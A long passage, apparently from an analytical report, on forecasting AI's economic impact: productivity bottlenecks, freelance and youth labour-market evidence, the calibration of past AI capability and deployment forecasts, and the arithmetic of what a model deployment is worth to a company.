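Here p is the share of the time that the improvement affects and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI doubles the speed of 30% of a job, the worker needs 70% + 15% = 85% of the original time. She can produce 1 ÷ 0.85 = 1.18 times as much, a gain of 18%. If AI did that part instantly, the gain would be only 43%.

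Amdahl's law assumes that the worker has to do every task in the same proportions as before. Economists usually allow some substitution, measured by a number σ. At σ = 0 the proportions are fixed. At σ = 1 people do so much more of the cheaper task that its share of total spending stays the same. For a part of the job that takes a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast:

output = ((1 − p) + p × s^(σ − 1))^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

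At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes s^p.) The effect of substitution is small when AI makes a modest difference and very large when it makes a big one:

| σ | 30% of the job twice as fast | 50% of the job five times as fast | 50% of the job instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +18% | +67% | +100% |
| 0.5 | +20% | +91% | +300% |
| 1 | +23% | +124% | no limit |

The middle column represents the engineer in METR's example, who split her day between documents and pull requests. If AI doubles the speed of a third of office work, the value of σ hardly affects the forecast. But if AI does half of all work almost for free, the forecast can range from a doubling of output to an explosion, depending on σ, which nobody has measured for AI.

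The same thing can happen between industries. Eloundou and colleagues mention Baumol's cost disease, in which labour-intensive services such as health care and education become relatively expensive because their productivity stays flat while wages rise elsewhere. If AI makes software and reports very cheap, people will spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on whatever AI can't do. Further improvements in software will then add less and less to total economic output.

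Quality can be a bottleneck as well as speed. In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory (1993), named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, one badly done task can ruin the whole product. Suppose a report has ten parts and is usable only if all ten are right. If each part is right 95% of the time, 60% of reports are usable. If AI raises five of the parts to 99.9%, 77% of reports are usable, and making those five perfect would add almost nothing. But the analyst's care over the other five parts becomes more valuable, because her mistakes are more likely to spoil an otherwise good report. Partial automation can make the remaining human work more valuable until AI can do that too.

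### The reply that firms reorganise

Amdahl's law takes p as given, but firms can change it. Early electric factories are the standard example. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big improvements came decades later, when owners put a small motor on each machine and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work.

Something similar could happen in offices. The software company that tried to double its output used automated reviewers for much of the checking, which would otherwise have slowed its developers. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) reports that people use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation and that some of these tasks become a regular part of their work. A marketer who builds her own data dashboard no longer has to wait for an engineer, and a list of tasks leaves out that waiting time.

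If reorganisation raised the affected part of a job from 30% to 60%, doubling its speed would increase output by 43% instead of 18%. This is a good reason not to treat today's bottlenecks as permanent. They will remain in the short run, though, because redesigning a business is slow and expensive, and some checks prevent mistakes that would harm a patient or break the law. Forecasts should therefore use the current p for next year but allow it to grow by 2036.

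### Freelance markets

Productivity statistics can't yet show whether the high or low estimates are right. Acemoglu's figure implies a gain of less than 0.1 percentage points a year, far smaller than the usual year-to-year changes. Labour markets for work exposed to AI might show an effect sooner, especially freelance markets, where clients who no longer need someone can stop posting jobs.

Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles studied 49,610 freelancers who completed 2.26 million contracts on Upwork between January 2021 and March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Siddiq and Zhang also tested how well a freelancer's profile, education, job history and client ratings predict who gets hired. The combined predictive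 power of these factors fell by about 7.8% in exposed categories, while the hourly rate became a better predictor.

So clients still hired people, but gave more weight to price. According to UCLA Anderson Review, more of the work now goes to cheaper, less experienced freelancers who can use AI to improve what they deliver. A forecaster who looked only at the number of contracts would miss most of the effect on an experienced freelancer, who may lose work to cheaper competitors even if total demand recovers.

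Raw counts of job postings give a much bleaker picture. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, cites data from the firm Vollna showing that Upwork postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories in 2025, including by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3% and the whole market by 19.1%. The larger fall in entry-level projects does not necessarily contradict the shift towards less experienced freelancers, because "entry-level" is a label clients give to projects, and a cheap freelancer can also win projects without it.

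AI caused only part of the drop. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that Upwork is also getting fewer new clients because of changes to Google search. The company cut its 2026 revenue forecast from $760–790 million to $730–750 million, assuming both faster automation and no improvement in the labour market. Siddiq and Zhang's 7% is a better estimate of AI's own effect because it covers the most exposed categories specifically. It may be too low if AI has also reduced demand in categories that seem less exposed.

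A November 2026 report by OpenAI and Upwork examines the work AI creates. According to MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), fixed-price projects that involved AI had budgets about 52% higher than others in the same subcategory and month. Hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, while hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. The larger budgets therefore seem to pay for larger projects, with little increase in hourly pay. These are associations, and both companies benefit from the idea that AI creates work for freelancers.

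Huxiu also reports that Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while the average income per contract fell by 13%. These figures imply that total spending on the contracts rose by about 65%. Demand is growing, but many freelancers are competing for the work. Nearly half of the AI-related projects in information technology require expert experience, so a translator who has lost small jobs can't easily move into them.

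### Employees and layoffs

Freelancers are a small part of the workforce. The clearest warning about employees comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or growing.

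Critics point out that interest rates also rose sharply in 2022 and that technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Both would have hurt young programmers even without AI. To account for such shocks, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affects all of a firm's staff equally. They also found similar results when they left out technology companies. Their method can't remove the effect of a shock that affects only junior staff in exposed jobs, such as a firm's decision to stop training graduates or to move that work abroad. The Budget Lab at Yale University studied the whole US workforce in October 2025 and found no clear disruption from AI.

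In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) measured exposure to AI by how people actually use Claude. Across 321 occupations, they found no effect on employment, but real wage growth in the most exposed occupations was 6.7% lower after 2023. They estimated the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The effect was largest for service workers, at 24.3%, and absent among top earners. Service jobs with heavy Claude use are probably rare, so the 24.3% may depend on a few occupations.

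The lack of an overall effect on employment is compatible with a sharp fall in employment among young people. If 8% of an occupation's workers are aged 22 to 25 and their number falls by 13%, total employment in the occupation falls by only about 1%, which a study of yearly averages could easily miss. The results on pay are harder to reconcile, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted through hiring and barely through wages.

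Layoffs give a smaller number. *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, a Fortune article from December 2026, reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in an economy where employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. The count depends on what companies choose to announce. Some may blame AI because it sounds better to investors than weak sales, while others may prefer not to mention AI. The count also leaves out people who were never hired, such as new graduates, which is why Lorica (2026), in *AI and the Job Market*, recommends watching hiring as well as layoffs.

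Goldman Sachs also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 above its trend. Subtracting this from the running total of announced layoffs would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the construction figure is the number of extra jobs at one time. Construction jobs also end when the building is finished, and few laid-off customer service workers will become electricians.

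Hiring of young workers is therefore the most useful early measure for a forecast. The 13% relative decline built up in a little under three years, and at the same pace it would reach about 24% by the end of 2027. A reasonable 80% range for that date is 10% to 35%, because it is uncertain how much of the decline AI caused and because models have improved a great deal since 2025. The forecast could be checked against the same payroll records.

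## Using the record of past forecasts to set error ranges

The 80% ranges in earlier sections, such as 10% to 35% for the relative fall in young workers' employment, rest partly on judgement. A forecaster can make a range less arbitrary by checking how far earlier forecasts of the same kind missed. Enough AI forecasts can now be compared with outcomes to give a rough idea of the typical error, although the best-known ones are a biased sample.

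### Scoring a forecast

The simplest test of a set of ranges is to count how many outcomes fall inside them. Ten 80% ranges should contain about eight outcomes, but a forecaster whose ranges are the right width will still, by chance, get six or fewer inside about 12% of the time, and five or fewer about 3% of the time. Six out of ten is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence, while five is fairly strong. These odds assume independent outcomes, and ten forecasts about the same model could all miss for one reason. Very wide ranges will also pass this test, so of two forecasters who pass, the one with narrower ranges is more useful.

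For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score, which the blogger accelxr, in *Automated Oracle*, gives as:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ(p − o)²

Here N is the number of questions, p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, score about 0.096 on a test called ForecastBench, and the general public scores about 0.121. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still score above 0. If she gives 80% to events that happen 80% of the time, she averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Scores depend on how hard the questions are, so they are comparable only between people who answered the same questions.

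For a quantity that grows exponentially, such as a time horizon, it makes sense to measure the error in doublings:

error = log₂(outcome ÷ forecast)

If the forecast was 20 hours, an outcome of 40 is an error of +1 doubling and an outcome of 10 is an error of −1. If past errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of one doubling, the middle 80% of them fall within 1.28 doublings of zero, which is a factor of about 2.4 (2^1.28) either way. An 80% range around a median of 100 hours would then run from about 41 to 243 hours.

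### Capability forecasts and their outcomes

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about risks to humanity, including AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the first 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI did reach that level by 2025. Across that question and questions about three language benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

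Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat this rule either. Many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly, which favours simple rules.

People who follow AI closely did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, forecast where benchmarks would stand at the end of 2025:

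| Benchmark | Score at the end of 2024 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. In log-odds, the four percentage forecasts have a typical error (root mean square) of 0.65. For a one-year forecast of 60%, that gives an 80% range of 39% to 78%. One person's range should be wider, because this one is based on only four errors, all from a group median.

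The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks its models pose. The median forecaster gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the Brier score is (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) ÷ 3 = 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show that the forecasters were poor. Most of the error came from the weapons question, where they had underestimated how much models would help people without expert training.

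The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert expected the longest task that a model could do with 80% reliability to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, about a fifth of the model's 50% horizon. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, whose 50% horizon is about 40 hours, its 80% horizon is nearly 8 hours. That is 1.2 doublings above the experts' median for the end of 2026, and they didn't expect 8 hours until 2030.

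The panel was also too cautious about mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025 about the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven famous problems. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). An AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November 2026. If the chance is the same each year, 60% by 2040 implies only about 7% by November 2026.

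Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, is unusual in publishing full ranges for her forecasts and then reviewing them. In January 2026 her median forecast for the leading 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours and could, at least some of the time, complete 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. In March Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end figure would exceed 100 hours.

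The 40 hours that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra lies between the two. The January median was 0.7 doublings below it, and the March guess, taken as 100 hours, was 1.3 doublings above it. The original range held up reasonably well, with the outcome at the upper edge of its middle 60%. This comparison is provisional, because METR has changed its tasks since January and could still report a longer horizon for a newer model. Cotra's January median for the Epoch Capabilities Index was also too low, at 169 against November's record of 174, a gap of about four months of progress. A year earlier she had overestimated nearly every benchmark in the AI Digest survey, though she still came third.

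### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Many readers took it as a firm prediction. According to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, the group said in January 2026 that it had never been confident of that year. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved its dates only slightly earlier in August 2026.

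The November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), changed the forecasts much more. It forecasts when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the earliest forecast in the group was Daniel Kokotajlo's, which gave a 50% chance of this happening by the start of 2029. By November, all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

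The main cause was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Their August models had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. An error in the models is a more likely explanation than chance, although a forecaster who makes many predictions will sometimes see a 4% event. Lifland and colleagues are looking for such an error. The methods they now use give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Several of these methods depend on the same METR estimate, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than that range.

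A scenario can be too slow on one measure and far too fast on another, so asking whether *AI 2027* "came true" isn't very informative. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speed-up in research at Anthropic is five months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario's task lengths are 111 times those that agents inside OpenAI complete with 80% success, which makes them too high by almost seven doublings.

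### Forecasts of deployment and job loss

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five or ten years. 快科技's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, calls the prediction overoptimistic. The ten years have now passed, and Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026) reports that US radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025. Dans's *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists* (2026) reports that demand for them has risen 26% and that nearly all of them use AI daily.

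Hinton's advice assumed that software would read scans better than radiologists and that hospitals would then not need radiologists. The second claim has clearly failed so far. The evidence about pay and demand doesn't settle the first, because hospitals could need more radiologists even if software read every scan better. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) also cites a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, but that is evidence about a different job, because technologists operate the scanners and don't interpret the images as radiologists do.

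In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. Google's figure of 75% for 2026 suggests that he was too early even for a leading AI company, and presumably more so for ordinary firms, but he was right about the direction and the change came quickly.

In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. By November 2026 another company, Waymo, was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo had just paused its freeway service across the US, though, after several cars entered a construction closure. Much of the delay in driverless cars came from situations they couldn't handle, although people often cite them as a technology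 that worked long before society adopted it. Musk's forecast was therefore wrong about capability as well as deployment.

Some predictions of job loss are still open. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* puts US unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026. The rise he warned of had not happened by then, but the period he gave runs until 2030. He also said "could", which makes the forecast hard to score even if the outcome is clear.

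### Were capability forecasts too low and deployment forecasts too high?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. Many people go further and say that forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how soon it will change the world. The record supports only part of this. For forecasts of quantities that can double, the errors were:

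| Forecast | Median | Outcome | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, end of 2026 (Cotra, January) | 24 hours | about 40 hours | +0.7 |
| 50% horizon, end of 2026 (Cotra, March) | over 100 hours | about 40 hours | −1.3 |
| 80% horizon, end of 2026 (expert panel, spring) | 3.4 hours | about 8 hours, estimated | +1.2 |
| AI companies' revenue, 2025 (AI Digest survey) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +0.9 |
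| Americans naming technology as the top problem, 2025 (same survey) | 2% | 0.6% | −1.7 |

Capability forecasts by general experts and superforecasters were mostly too low, both in the 2022 tournament and on the expert panel. Forecasts by people who already expected fast progress were about right on average, and sometimes too high. For example, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that there had been good arguments for expecting an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. Forecasters should therefore consider who made a forecast before correcting it for "underestimating AI".

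The claim about deployment is weaker. Hinton, Amodei and Musk were all too early, but their forecasts are single remarks by famous people, while most of the capability forecasts come from surveys that publish every result. The AI Digest survey included only one forecast about commercial use, a revenue forecast that was too low by nearly half. Forecasts of specific jobs disappearing and of machines working in the physical world have tended to be too early, but that doesn't show that people overestimate how quickly customers will buy AI.

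People remember failed forecasts more than correct ones, which makes the record look worse than it is. Hinton's remark was the subject of at least four articles in 2026 alone, and a correct forecast from 2016 would probably not have attracted as much attention. Forecasts written down before the outcomes were known are a better source. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded all 69 of its forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But it gave no probabilities for them, so the 48% hit rate could mean good judgement on bold predictions or overconfidence on safe ones.

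Many of the other forecasts are too vague to grade. Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated in 2013 that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, "perhaps" within "a decade or two". Their estimate described what machines might be able to do, but many people remember it as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

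Forecasters' interests also matter. Amodei sells a coding model, Musk sells cars, and Lifland and colleagues use their dates to argue for an urgent pause in AI development. These interests don't make them wrong, but they may state publicly only some of what they believe, and a statement that attracts customers or supporters is more likely to become famous. When there are enough past forecasts to check, their accuracy is a better guide than the forecaster's motives.

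Forecasts by large groups are a useful alternative where they exist. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Events happened about as often as the platforms' probabilities implied, but the forecasts had systematic errors in some of the most consequential areas, so good average calibration doesn't guarantee good odds on AI. In Manifold's betting market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025), one set of early odds put the chance of a horizon of 16 hours or more at only 15%, and METR reported a horizon that long in May 2026.

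### Setting a range and deciding what will change it

A forecaster can combine these lessons in six steps:

1. **Fix the question.** Besides the quantity and the date, decide what happens if the measure changes. METR revised its task set twice in 2026.
2. **Start from the trend.** Use it as the median unless there is a specific reason not to, since individual experts rarely beat it.
3. **Collect past errors.** Use forecasts of the same kind, made about as far ahead, and convert the errors to doublings or log-odds.
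4. **Calculate the range.** Multiply the typical error by 1.28 for an 80% range, or by more if there are only a few errors to go on.
5. **Ask for other forecasts.** Take the median of several that people made separately. AI can supply some of them cheaply. In Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, professional forecasters had no statistically significant lead over a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots, though they easily beat a team of all 274.
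6. **Write down the update rule.** Decide now which evidence will move the forecast, and by how much.

The recent trend gives a median 50% time horizon of about 400 hours in late 2027. The three horizon errors in the table have a root mean square of 1.1 doublings. With so few errors, the normal distribution's multiplier of 1.28 is too small. Student's t-distribution, the standard correction for small samples, gives 1.64. Multiplying 1.1 by 1.64 gives a range of 1.8 doublings either way, a factor of about 3.5, or roughly 115 to 1,400 hours. This is wider than the 130 to 700 hours from varying the growth rate alone, because it also reflects errors in measurement and judgement. It may still be too narrow, since all three errors depend on the same reading of about 40 hours.

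Forecast errors usually grow with time. Suppose the standard deviation is one doubling after one year. If each year's surprises are independent, it grows to 1.4 doublings after two years, and the 80% range runs from the forecast divided by 3.5 to the forecast multiplied by 3.5. If the error comes from getting the growth rate wrong, the standard deviation grows to two doublings, and the factor is 5.9 instead of 3.5. The wider range is safer because most of the uncertainty about AI progress is about the growth rate.

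Cotra's forecast shows why an update rule is useful. Her January median implied a doubling about every 5.7 months. At that rate, the 12 hours measured in February would have become about 45 hours by the end of the year. The measurement had an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings, and her January forecast had a standard deviation of roughly the same size. Giving equal weight to her January median of 24 hours and the 45-hour projection produces √(24 × 45), or about 33 hours, which is closer to 40 than either 24 or 100 is. She had other reasons for raising her forecast, including agents that had written a C compiler, but under a rule fixed in January she would have had to justify each extra doubling.

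In general, new evidence gets the weight w = a² ÷ (a² + b²), where a is the standard deviation of the old forecast and b is the standard deviation of a forecast based on the new evidence, both in doublings. If the horizon is on track to reach 400 hours at the end of 2027, it should be about 127 hours in the middle of the year. If METR reports 64 hours instead, taking that result at face value halves the year-end forecast to 200 hours. With equal weights (a = b), the forecast falls to √(400 × 200), or about 280 hours.

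Deployment forecasts need a separate probability for each condition. Suppose a hospital group is forecasting whether it will let software report routine scans without a radiologist by the end of 2028. It gives an 80% chance that the software will be good enough, a 40% chance that regulators and insurers will allow it if so, and a 50% chance that the group will then adopt it. The combined probability is 16%. A new model that was certain to be good enough would raise it only to 20%, while a rule change that made permission certain would raise it to 40%. The group should therefore decide in advance to revise its forecast only slightly after a new benchmark record and much more after a regulator's decision.

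## Forecasting what a deployment is worth to a company

Once a company has estimated what a model can do, it can start working out what that is worth with a single task. The arithmetic is short, but two of the inputs, the time employees spend checking the model's work and the errors they miss, have to come from the company's own records or trials.

### The value of one delegated task

Suppose a model attempts a task and an employee checks the result. If the work is good, the company saves the cost of having a person do it. If she rejects it, a person does the task in the usual way, and the company has paid for the model and the checking without saving anything. So:

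value = success rate × human cost − model cost − checking cost − (chance of a missed error × its cost)

A missed error is a fault that the checker passes and that does harm later. Its cost is everything the company loses compared with having a person do the task. Take a task that costs $100 when a person does it. The model succeeds 70% of the time and costs $5 per attempt, checking costs $20, and there is a 3% chance of a missed error that costs $500:

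- Human work saved: 70% × $100 = $70
- Model: −$5
- Checking: −$20
- Missed errors: 3% × $500 = −$15
- Value: $30

If checking takes 50 minutes of an employee's time instead of 20, at $60 an hour, it costs $50 instead of $20 and the value is zero.

The break-even success rate is the total of the other costs divided by the human cost. Here it is ($5 + $20 + $15) ÷ $100, or 40%. If checking costs $50 instead of $20, the rate rises to 70%.

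The break-even success rate of 40% is probably too low, because it assumes that missed errors stay at 3% of tasks however often the model fails. The 3% comes from a model that fails on 30% of tasks and a checker who misses a tenth of those failures. If she misses a tenth of failures at any success rate, a worse model leads to more missed errors, and the break-even rate rises to 50%. At 40% success, the company would lose $15 per task.

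People make mistakes too, so only the errors a model adds reduce the value of delegating. If employees working alone make a $500 error in 1% of tasks, the company already loses $5 a task, and delegating is worth $35 a task instead of $30. Rejected work can also save or waste time. At the firm that sells market reports, repairing a bad draft sometimes took less time than starting again and sometimes took more, so the formula should include the average difference.

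### From one task to a year of work

Suppose the company does 10,000 such tasks a year and can delegate 40% of them. Delegating those 4,000 tasks saves $120,000 a year. Connecting the model to the company's systems, writing instructions and training staff costs $100,000, which leaves net savings of $20,000 in the first year. If upkeep costs $30,000 in each later year, net savings rise to $90,000 a year.

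The first-year gain would disappear if five fewer tasks per hundred succeeded, or if checking took five more minutes per task. The company also gets the $120,000 only if it pays for fewer hours or sells more work.

A company that looks only at the average success rate can miss tasks that lose money. Suppose the model's 70% average comes from a 95% success rate on half of the delegated tasks and 45% on the other half. If the checker misses a tenth of the failures in each group, delegating a task saves an average of $67.50 in the first group and loses $7.50 in the second. The company would save $135,000 a year instead of $120,000 with the same model if its employees did the second group of tasks.

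### What a better model changes

Suppose a new model raises the success rate from 70% to 85% at the same price. Missed errors fall from 3% to 1.5%, and the value of a task rises from $30 to $52.50. A free model with the old success rate would add only $5 per task. For tasks like these, a company has much more to gain from a higher success rate than from a lower price.

The new model doesn't reduce the integration cost, and it doesn't automatically reduce checking, because someone still has to read all 100 results to find the 15 bad ones. Even a perfect model would be worth only $75 a task while the company kept checking every result.

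The company can calculate when to stop checking every task. Checking costs $20 a task and catches nine in ten failures, each of which would have cost $500, so it pays for itself as long as the model fails more than 4.4% of the time. Above about 96% success, the company would do better to check only a sample. If a missed error costs $5,000, the threshold rises to about 99.6%, so people will keep checking high-stakes work for much longer. The model has to meet the threshold on each kind of task, since a good average can hide poor results on some of them.

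Better models may make checking harder, because a checker may pay less attention when failures are rare and the work looks polished. If she misses 30% of the new model's failures instead of 10%, missed errors rise to 4.5% of tasks and the value falls from $52.50 to $37.50, eliminating two-thirds of the improvement.

A better model could also raise the share of work the company can delegate. But if employees have to do the other 60% because of privacy rules or client contact, the company can't delegate more until the rules or the business change.

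### Testing on the company's own work

A company can estimate most of these numbers in a few weeks:

1. **Sample past tasks at random.** Draw them from a complete list of last quarter's work, because staff who choose examples tend to choose tidy ones. Remove the finished versions, and any later messages about them, from the files the model can read.
2. **Fix the rules first.** Choose the model, effort setting, tools and spending limit the company would really use, and write down what counts as acceptable.
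3. **Grade blind.** Mix the model's results with employees' finished work and don't tell the graders which is which. The acceptance rate for employees' work shows how strict the graders are.
4. **Time the checking.** Ask other employees to check the model's results as they would on an ordinary day, without seeing the original answer. Then have an expert look for what they missed.
5. **Compare with ordinary working.** For several weeks, assign new tasks at random to be done with or without AI, and record all the hours, including briefing and rework.

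Only the last step measures briefing and waiting time. It can have the same bias as METR's trials if employees hold tasks back, so the company should assign every task that arrives.

*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) points out that testing on part of a benchmark can save money but cover the wrong groups of tasks. A company's own tests can have the same problem. If invoices make up 80% of the work and contracts 20%, a random sample of 100 tasks will contain only about 20 contracts, too few to judge performance on contracts separately. The company should sample more contracts if it might delegate them.

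For a success rate p measured on n tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 70 successes in 100 tasks, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so the true success rate could plausibly be from 61% to 79%. If the other inputs stay the same, the company's first-year result ranges from a loss of $16,000 to a gain of $56,000. Cutting the margin to five points would take about 320 tasks.

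Missed errors are harder to measure because they are rare. If the expert finds three in 100 tasks, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. At $500 each, missed errors would cost between $3 and $43 a task. Uncertainty about the success rate produces a much narrower range. Even if she finds none, the rate could be as high as 3%. The company can learn more by planting 100 results with known faults among the work to be checked. If the checkers catch 90, they probably catch between 84% and 96% of such faults overall.

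When comparing two models, the company should give both the same tasks, because this reduces the margin of error. If one model succeeds on 70 of 100 tasks and the other on 65 of a different 100, the margin of error on the five-point difference is about 13 points. If both attempt the same 100 tasks, and on 20 of them one succeeds where the other fails, the margin falls to about nine points. The five-point lead is still smaller than that, so the company might as well choose on price.

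### Choosing a model by the cost of accepted work

Prices per token are a poor guide to what a task will cost. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 launched at the same price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Fable 5.1 cost more than twice as much per task as Astra because it used more tokens. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that when the firm MindStudio gave both models a set of coding projects, Astra cost $198 and Fable 5.1 cost $113. One possible reason is that OpenAI charged four times as much for cached tokens, which are text that a model has already processed and reads again.

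A model with a high price per token can be the cheapest to run. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) compares agents whose success rates on a set of command-line tasks were statistically tied. Among the four with list prices, the median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47, and the cheapest agent used the model with the highest price per token.

Agents' Last Exam has some of the most useful cost data for office and technical work. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built it from projects that professionals had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks, in fields from finance to mould design. Software does nearly all the grading. They report that one attempt by a leading agent costs $3 to $10 on average. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard gives newer results with estimated total costs, which the table divides among the 152 tasks. The last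 column adds $20 of checking to every attempt, as in the earlier example:

| Model | Tasks passed | Model cost per attempt | Model cost per pass | Cost per pass with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | $8.82 | $23 | $76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | $7.24 | $21 | $80 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 32.2% | $2.09 | $6 | $69 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 25.7% | $28.55 | $111 | $189 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.0% | $0.14 | $0.55 | $81 |

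An attempt by Opus 5.5 costs more than 60 times as much as one by Luna. But when the company pays someone to check every attempt, a good result from Opus costs slightly less, because Luna produces more failures to check.

If two models need the same amount of checking, the more expensive one is worth buying when its lead in success rate, multiplied by the cost of paying a person to do the task, exceeds its extra cost per attempt. Opus leads Luna by 13.2 percentage points and costs $8.68 more per attempt, so it is the better choice when paying a person would cost more than about $66. The threshold for choosing Opus over Sol is about $114. Work that takes a professional days costs far more than either amount, so the strongest model would usually be worth its price. But Opus passed only nine more tasks than Sol out of 152, a gap that could be due to chance.

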